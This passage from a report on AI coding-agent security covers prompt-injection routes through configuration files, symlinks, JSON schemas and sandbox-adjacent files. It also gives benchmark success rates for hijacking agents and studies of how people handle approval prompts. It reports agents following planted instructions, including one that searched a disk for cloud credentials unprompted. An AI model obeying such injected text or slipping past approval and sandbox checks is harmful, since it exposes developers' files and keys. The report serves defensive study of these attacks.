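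Even a complete list of protected files doesn't help if the editor fails to recognise a file on it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) records that Cursor treated capital and small letters as different when it checked for protected files, although some file systems don't. Injected text could therefore make the agent change a protected file and run code. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. Copilot had a comparable problem two months after its sensitive-file check appeared. According to *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (connor4312, 2025), an agent influenced by an attacker could get past the check and edit the project's settings. The fix was to validate the file paths that the agent supplied.

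The dialog can also name the wrong file. Wiz's research on symbolic links covered six tools, and The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified an apparently harmless settings file as the user's shell configuration, but the dialog showed the developer only the harmless name.

Windsurf wrote the change to disk before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared. Augment, another coding assistant, showed no dialog. Both companies had acknowledged the problem by 8 July 2026, but neither had fixed it.

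VS Code warns that auto-approval modes can also bypass the sensitive-file check, so a developer who turns off tedious prompts for terminal commands may turn off the prompts for settings files too.

### The cost of closing a feature

A list of sensitive files does little against the schema attack, because almost any JSON file can refer to a schema. Asking the user to confirm every edit to a JSON file would produce many prompts, most of them for harmless edits. Controlling the editor's request for the schema makes more sense than controlling the edit.

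Cursor closed this route in version 0.51.0 by turning schema downloads off, but honest users lost features too. In a forum thread, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complained of losing suggestions and explanations even for the most common project files, and called coding without them "truly horrible".

VS Code has a setting that allows schema downloads only from trusted sites, which is a better compromise. A Cursor employee agreed in the thread that this was the proper solution, but said Cursor did not yet support it and gave no date. The employee suggested turning downloads back on only in trusted projects. As the user pointed out, an agent working in such a project could still read and leak files from elsewhere on the machine.

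Another weakness of the suggested workaround is that it puts the permission in the project's settings file, which a stranger's project could already include. Kiro and VS Code have moved some permissions out of the project for similar reasons.

### Patches and warnings

Vendors disagreed on whether these were flaws in their products. The schema attack received CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but not for Copilot or Kiro. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic addressed both the schema and program-setting attacks on Claude Code with a security warning.

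Anthropic's *VS Code Extension (Beta)* warns users that if they let Claude Code edit files automatically, it may change configuration files that the editor then executes, and that this can bypass the prompts for terminal commands. The warning describes the problem accurately and is clearer than most vendors' advisories.

A warning is easier to defend for Claude Code than it would be for Cursor or Copilot, which made edits without confirmation by default. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files, so a user has to choose to give up that protection. But someone who turns on automatic edits to save time on source code will probably not expect to be giving permission to run programs. A confirmation prompt for edits to the few files that matter would have reached everyone, including users who don't read the warning.

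Anthropic took a similar position on Wiz's report, calling the attack "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. This argument is weaker, because a developer who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change to another. Claude Code now warns about symbolic links. Anthropic says it added the warning as routine hardening before Wiz reported the problem.

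### The same weakness in 2026

Sandboxes did not remove the problem, because many of them confine only the agent. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a program outside later trusted. One closely resembles Marzouk's second route. A Python project often has its own copy of the program that runs Python code, and the agent could modify that copy. Cursor's Python extension then ran the modified copy outside the sandbox while looking for available versions of Python.

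Cursor fixed this flaw. Google lowered the severity of two flaws in Antigravity because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing injected text. One of the two involved a VS Code task file that the agent could write. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch either flaw.

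Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval whenever an agent changes files that can start programs. They also want tools to record whether the user, the repository or the agent wrote a file, which addresses the cause more directly. An editor with this record could ignore a setting written by the agent until a person approved it, even if the first approval prompt had failed. Another option is NVIDIA's recommendation to sandbox the entire editor and everything it starts.

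Newer features have also had flaws. The Powers flaw in Kiro leaked data through a download feature, as the schema attack did. The attacker put the instructions in a folder name. AVID's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* dates the report of the flaw to December 2025.

The file-reading flaw in VS Code's built-in browser also affected Codex and Claude Desktop. Help Net Security explains that vendors had relaxed the usual browser rules so that an agent could preview a project or read a page. Anthropic declined Forever Security's 23 July report but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Codex, like VS Code, still had no fix in late October.

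### Use in real attacks

Marzouk's audit shows that the weakness was common among popular editors, and the later findings support Marzouk's interpretation. But the audit doesn't show how often anyone exploits the weakness, or how often a model would obey the injected text, as all these attacks require. CISA recorded no exploitation of Cursor's capital-letter flaw when it assessed the flaw in October 2025, and The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks using Wiz's symbolic-link technique.

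However, attackers have used configuration files to start malicious programs. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, which used seven kinds of configuration file to start the same program. The files belonged to Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers (tools that install a project's dependencies). Depending on the file, the program could start when a developer opened the folder or installed the dependencies.

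Miasma is evidence that criminals understand the editor's part in the attack, but not that they use prompt injection to trigger it. An attacker who can put a configuration file in a project does not need to get a model to write one. Prompt injection is useful when the attacker can supply only text, for example in a public issue or on a web page, and needs the agent to write the file.

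## How well the models resist injected instructions

Most of the attacks described so far fail if the model ignores the planted text. If a model always ignored it, a missing confirmation prompt or a badly written allowlist would be much less dangerous. AI companies have put a lot of work into training their models to ignore such text, and the newest models are far more resistant than those of 2025. Their resistance is hard to quantify, because the measured rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers used.

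### The models of 2025

The GitHub researcher who found the Copilot flaws also observed how different models reacted to malicious issues. Tool output could lead each of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the best models available, to do something entirely different from what the user had asked. The models often didn't obey the injected instructions at first, so an attacker had to put some effort into writing them. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most thoroughly trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably.

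VS Code also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. This makes the agent more consistent, which is useful for coding, but it also means an attack that works once will probably work again on the same prompt.

Rehberger had a similar experience with Amazon Q, where the model refused some suspicious commands but he still took control of the machine. An attacker can try again after a refusal.

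### AIShellJack

GitHub's researcher and Rehberger each looked for an attack that worked, so their demonstrations don't show how often attacks succeed. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the success rate with a testing program called AIShellJack. They hid an instruction in a rule file, opened an open-source project in the editor, and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. AIShellJack recorded every terminal command the agent then ran.

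The team wrote 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Most of the texts described an action, such as creating a user account, and left the model to work out the command. In one test, Cursor's agent began searching the whole disk for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the folder where users keep their files, which the attacker's text hadn't told it to do.

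The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102, and set both editors to run every command without human confirmation. The results therefore show roughly how often a harmful command would have reached the approval prompt if there had been one. On the same TypeScript project, the attack success rates were:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode (Cursor picks the model) | 83.4% |
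| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The team also tested Cursor's Auto mode on four other projects, and attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time across all five. In the often-quoted range of 41% to 84%, the low figure is for Copilot with Gemini and the high figure is for Auto mode's worst project. Maloyan and Namiot mistakenly present it as a range across attack types, with persistence (keeping access after a break-in) at the bottom and data theft at the top. In the original results for Auto mode, data theft was the least successful category, at 55.6%.

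Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed injected instructions far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so the program around the model can matter as much as the choice of model. The researchers couldn't explain the difference because they had no access to the agents' full conversations. An agent that ran only ordinary commands may have recognised the attack or simply overlooked the instruction. At least once in Cursor, Gemini called a change to the machine's login settings sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but still proposed them.

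The team ran each test only once and counted an attack as successful even if the agent completed only part of it. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that in 89.6% of the successful attacks, the agent had followed all the injected instructions, so counting partial successes probably made little difference.

The wording of an attack matters much more than the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the team varied the request, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. When the team varied the text around the planted instruction, between 0 and 19 succeeded. A team that tested the same version of Cursor with less persuasive texts could have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

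Human confirmation for terminal commands would not have caught every harmful command either. In a further experiment, the agent followed planted instructions to write the harmful commands into a program file in 277 of 314 tests. If a developer later runs that program, the commands run too, with nothing to trigger a confirmation prompt in the editor.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues revisited these results in May 2026 in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They acknowledge that assistants sometimes refuse suspicious commands, but expect filtering to remain fragile as long as trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model in the same stream of text. Their argument about the design still holds, but the attack success rates were already out of date in May 2026 because newer models had become much harder to trick.

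### The Trajectory Labs test

The clearest evidence of improvement in coding agents comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 indirect injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud.

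Each agent ran with approvals turned off, and then in a mode where a reviewer model decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these attack success rates:

| Agent and model | No reviewer | Reviewer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Each model had 720 runs, so these percentages correspond to two successful attacks in 2,160 runs for the three unguarded Claude models, and 137 in 720 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer reduced the 137 to 42, preventing about 70% of the successful attacks on Codex. The test provides very little evidence about how much the reviewer helped Claude. Even if the reviewer had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successful attacks on the three models in another 2,160 independent runs.

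The gap between the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck, but it may differ in ordinary use. Anthropic paid for the test and published a comparison that favours its own products. The attacks originally targeted Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. This could have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they share its weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic had since trained those weaknesses away.

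Both agents also used Trajectory Labs' browser tool, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks where it operated a browser through screenshots, so its overall rate may overstate the risk to a developer whose agent only reads text files. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic says the update could change them.

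### Results from other tests

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents and turns the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 1.0% and 4.8%.

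*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Opus 5 had done better only weeks earlier, with an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the July version of the benchmark. The September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also begun testing with safety filters that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The measured rate more than doubled because of these changes to the test and the filters, so comparing scores across versions is a poor way to measure progress.

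OpenAI's results depend just as much on the choice of test. In the July benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the reverse order for OpenAI's own indirect attacks, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

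Sol failed on about 0.05% of OpenAI's direct attacks. The failure rate was about 75 times as high for indirect attacks, which matter more in an editor.

Models resist injected instructions better when coding than when operating a computer through its screen. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September benchmark, too, most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

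This advantage shrinks as editors give their agents browsers. The attack success rate in coding has also risen above zero in later tests. The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a later Anthropic system card in which attacks that adapted to the model succeeded in coding tasks 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the attacks had probably improved.

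### Many attempts at a low rate

A success rate of 0.09% is reassuring to a developer whose agent meets one malicious file, but an attacker can reach many developers with the same text. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At an attack success rate of 0.09%, a web page that 1,000 agents read will hijack only about 0.9 of them on average, but it has about a 59% chance of hijacking at least one. At 5.83%, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer, 40 attempts give the attacker about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. One victim may be enough for an attacker who wants the keys to a popular software package, because other developers will then install whatever the attacker adds to it.

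Attempts are usually not independent, though. An attack that has just failed is likely to fail again in the same situation, so extra attempts add less than the formula implies. The benchmarks that tested both single and repeated attempts show how much less:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
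| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. More than a third of the attacks on the model still failed after 100 attempts, although under the formula almost none should have. The 59% and 91% are therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps using the same kind of text. Even so, the measured rates rise steeply with repetition, so a single-attempt success rate understates the risk from anyone who can try more than once.

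The same problem makes Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks less reassuring. If the 720 runs of one Claude model were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the runs consist of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test contains only 72 separate observations, and the limit rises to about 4%. The real limit is probably somewhere between the two, since models' answers vary somewhat from run to run.

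That is a wide range for a product with millions of users. Testing new scenarios would narrow it far more than repeating the same ones.

### Attackers who adapt

Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can study one product and keep rewriting the text until it works. According to Anthropic's September system card, models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions typically do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the published rates describe attacks written for other models.

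Human testers may also miss many attacks that would work. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and compared it with human testers in indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. A model that looks safe when tested with attacks collected from people could be much weaker against a program that searches for new ones.

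The companies have still made real progress. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, discussed an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. Willison (2026) thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but says that 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" and still advises against using these models where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Schneier considers prevention impossible in general but says that blocking has become much better in specific cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

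Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the 0% attack success rate, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger had found an attack that worked 80% of the time against the same combination of model and reviewer. This seemed to justify Willison's earlier caution. It doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because Rehberger designed his attack for Claude Code, while the 72 scenarios came from attacks on an older model. But a developer whose project attracts a determined attacker faces conditions closer to those of Rehberger's test.

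## What people do at the approval prompt

AWS, Microsoft and Cursor all fixed flaws by adding confirmation prompts, and most of the industry relies on them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026 asked users to approve individual actions while the agent worked.

An approval prompt only helps if the user refuses dangerous commands, and vendors don't discuss in their advisories how often users do. Several groups studied this in 2026. Their results were mostly discouraging, although some kinds of approval prompt worked much better than others.

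### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a project built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

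The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The reviewer model that can replace a person in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model alone blocked 800 and the person alone blocked 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
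| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the model could block a command, together they would have stopped 943. That is six more than the model alone, an increase from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it requires someone to answer every prompt in every session.

Even a weak second check can be useful if it catches what the first one misses, but people mostly didn't catch what the model missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

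The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with approval fatigue.

But fatigue does not explain most of the missed commands. If every tester had kept up the early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands and still let around 870 through. Testers who approve everything unread also reach fifty prompts faster, which may account for some of the decline. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so it is hard to tell tired testers from hasty ones.

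### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose files and access keys are on the machine has a much better reason to read the prompt and would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study in the announcement that made its reviewer model the default for most subscribers, and used it as part of the justification. That is no reason to think the counts are wrong, but the company chose the commands and the setting. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in this study. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so we can't judge the model from the 89% without a false-alarm rate. This objection applies less to the 13.6% for people, because they approve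 nearly everything, and excessive caution can't explain a low score.

The commands were not prompt injections, either, since nobody had planted text in a file to lead the agent to them. It is hard to say whether this made them easier or harder to spot. A command that appears without context may be easier to notice than one that an agent has led up to over several steps and explained plausibly. Attackers also have good reason to avoid commands that look clearly dangerous, so people may well do worse against a real attack.

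Even if people in real projects did three times as well, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. A confirmation prompt with that miss rate reduces the number of successful attacks, because an attentive developer can reject a command that would otherwise run silently, but it is a weak defence on its own.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users would have good reason to approve even if they read each one, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking.

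Suppose that one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous. A developer who judged every prompt perfectly on safety would approve 99.9% of them, and one who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes careful users from careless ones. Actual users refuse about thirty in a thousand, presumably many of them for reasons unrelated to security, such as a bad approach to the task. The important figure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous prompts that users approve. Measuring it requires prompts that the researchers know to be dangerous, which the experiment had but the usage data lacked.

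Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything they see. They probably read plans more closely than commands, but a plan also gives them more to object to. It can be clumsy or miss a requirement, while a command to run the tests is rarely wrong.

The gap fits Wang and colleagues' argument for keeping people involved. They argue that a task description never contains everything the user wants and no model can recover the rest, so only the user can tell whether an action serves their purpose. People may be much better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood them than at spotting a harmful option in a shell command. If so, most permission prompts ask people to make the judgment they are worse at.

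People's settings are more informative than how often they click "approve". As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, at least about 48% of the people with rules allow practically everything.

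62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Some of those users have good reasons, such as working in a disposable container, where skipping the prompts risks little. But if a vendor fixes a flaw by adding another confirmation, the fix doesn't protect sessions with prompts off if the same setting also suppresses the new prompt, as auto-approval in VS Code can.

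### What developers say about their own habits

Software practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate.

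The interviews help explain the decline. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A participant with a deadline three hours away would read nothing and just test whether the result worked.

About three-quarters of respondents also said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is encouraging for vendors that ask only at a few sensitive points, as Kiro now does for edits to a project's build tasks. But it is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the testers, who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. The respondents and testers were different people in different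 settings, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful than other developers about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or contacting outside services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance.

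A harmful command from a prompt injection may leave no trace in the code, so a developer could review every line an agent wrote and never learn that it had also read an access key. To steal the key, an attacker needs the agent both to read it and to send it out through the internet or a connected tool. In the survey, 21% of respondents often approved the reading of secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet and connected tools.

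Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Only 46 people reported no such knowledge, and a survey can't establish cause. Still, the results don't support the idea that a few warnings in the documentation will make people read the prompts.

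Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without close checking. Perhaps careful people check both diffs and approval requests. Or inspecting a diff may help because it gives a reviewer something specific to check, which a bare command often does not.

### Prompts in reports of real damage

The surveys and experiments don't show how often a failed approval leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports involved 13 products, and most came from GitHub issues. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness.

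Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information. A few reports involved both problems. The two are connected, because people who can't learn anything from a prompt have little reason to keep it on.

Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports. Far more often, the model made a mistake, such as deleting files the user had asked it to rename, so the collection is mainly evidence about approval as a general safeguard. It also can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a bug report after reading a prompt and clicking "no".

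Even a careful reader would not have understood some of the prompts. In one test, the researchers asked Codex to replace a single word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt displayed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. The code's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one file, and a plain description of that change would have let anyone judge it in a second.

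Short commands can hide even more. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that quietly reads the user's private login key because one of the project's dependencies is malicious. The command on the screen is what the developer expected, so reading it more carefully would not help.

### Showing what an action will do

If people approve dangerous actions partly because they can't see the danger, better information should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 80 volunteers, who made 960 approval decisions in total (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

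In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows what went into the file can see that the action breaks the user's instruction. The same structure appeared in the Cursor flaw where an earlier step changed what a trusted command would do.

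The researchers gave each person one of four prompt designs and twelve requests, half of them malicious:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
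| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design shows the user a sentence or two about what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. It links to the evidence and leaves the decision to the user. People who used it approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the conventional prompt.

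Most of that improvement came from adding facts. The gain from arranging them better is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, the two most informative designs each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, only 20 people used each design, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The tasks were office work such as email and procurement, so developers might react differently. People using the most informative design also refused more harmless requests (17 of 120, compared with 10 with the simplest design) and took twice as long. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts would take almost half an hour, so prompts like these are practical only if there are few of them.

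A program has to discover a shell command's effects before it can show them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with the network off. Caper records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

Their example is a familiar command for clearing old build files and rebuilding the program. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history. The team tested pairs like this with a model as the approver. Without a report of the command's effects, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

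The experiment had no human reviewers, so it offers only indirect support for showing people a command's effects. But a person shown two identical lines of text has no more information to tell them apart than a model does. A report of one trial run also has limits, because a malicious program could detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until later.

Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system, YoloFS, also changes what the user is asked to approve. It lets the agent run commands but keeps the agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It interrupts the agent when something tries to access a sensitive file. With the malicious dependency, the developer would see a request to read a private login key, which is far easier to judge than a request to build the project.

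YoloFS also avoids the problem with Copilot's "keep" and "undo" buttons, because it leaves the original files unchanged until the user commits the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user. Users may still commit changes without reading the final list. YoloFS asks the user before sensitive reads, because a secret can't be recalled once it has left the machine.

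A simpler improvement would be to say whether an action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners weigh this when they decide, and recommend that prompts show it and give stronger warnings for irreversible actions. Current prompts often look the same whether the agent is about to delete a file that Git can restore or the only copy of a file.

### Fewer prompts

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that people would catch more if they saw fewer prompts, but an experiment from August 2026 indicates that the improvement may be limited.

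In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The assistant asked one group to approve each action. For another group, a model handled the routine actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

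People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those using the model and only about 40% for those using their own rules. The rules did reduce the number of prompts, from 18 to an average of 10.9.

This happened because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to the prompt, where they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything the task needed, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

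The group with the model saw ten prompts, seven of which they should have refused, while the group without it saw the same seven among eighteen. The group with the model approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% for the group without it, which suggests that fewer and more relevant prompts did not make people more discerning.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a developer would respond to the hundredth prompt of the day. Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome, so allowing it was hardly poor judgement. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

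The experiments nevertheless differ in a suggestive way. This is how people did with an ordinary prompt:

| Experiment | Bad requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People refused far more often when bad requests were common and judging them was the main job. The participants and tasks also differed, so the table is not proof that the rarity of bad requests caused the difference. But everyday coding is much more like Anthropic's session than the other two, since most developers will see very few injected commands among thousands of ordinary ones. Experiments full of attacks are therefore likely to overstate how well any approval prompt works.

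The best argument for fewer prompts may be that people can review each one more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even when its reviewer model is on. A developer who sees two such requests a day has time to spend a minute on each.

### Narrower permissions

Many prompts stop appearing because a user clicked "always allow", which usually grants a far wider permission than the request. Someone who meant to let an agent search one folder may have let it search the whole disk. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and that products offer no systematic way to narrow them.

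*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower or broader permissions. When an agent wants to search a sales folder, for instance, the user can allow searches in that folder from then on, but a later search of the home folder brings up a new prompt. VS Code similarly limits some approvals to one website or to commands that begin the same way, but ConLeash also takes into account where data would go and what the action would change.

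Of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had a habit of choosing "always allow" just to make prompts go away. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions. They chose a lasting permission in 13.3% of decisions with a conventional prompt, where the only lasting choice covered the whole tool. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions in ConLeash, so those actions needed no new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

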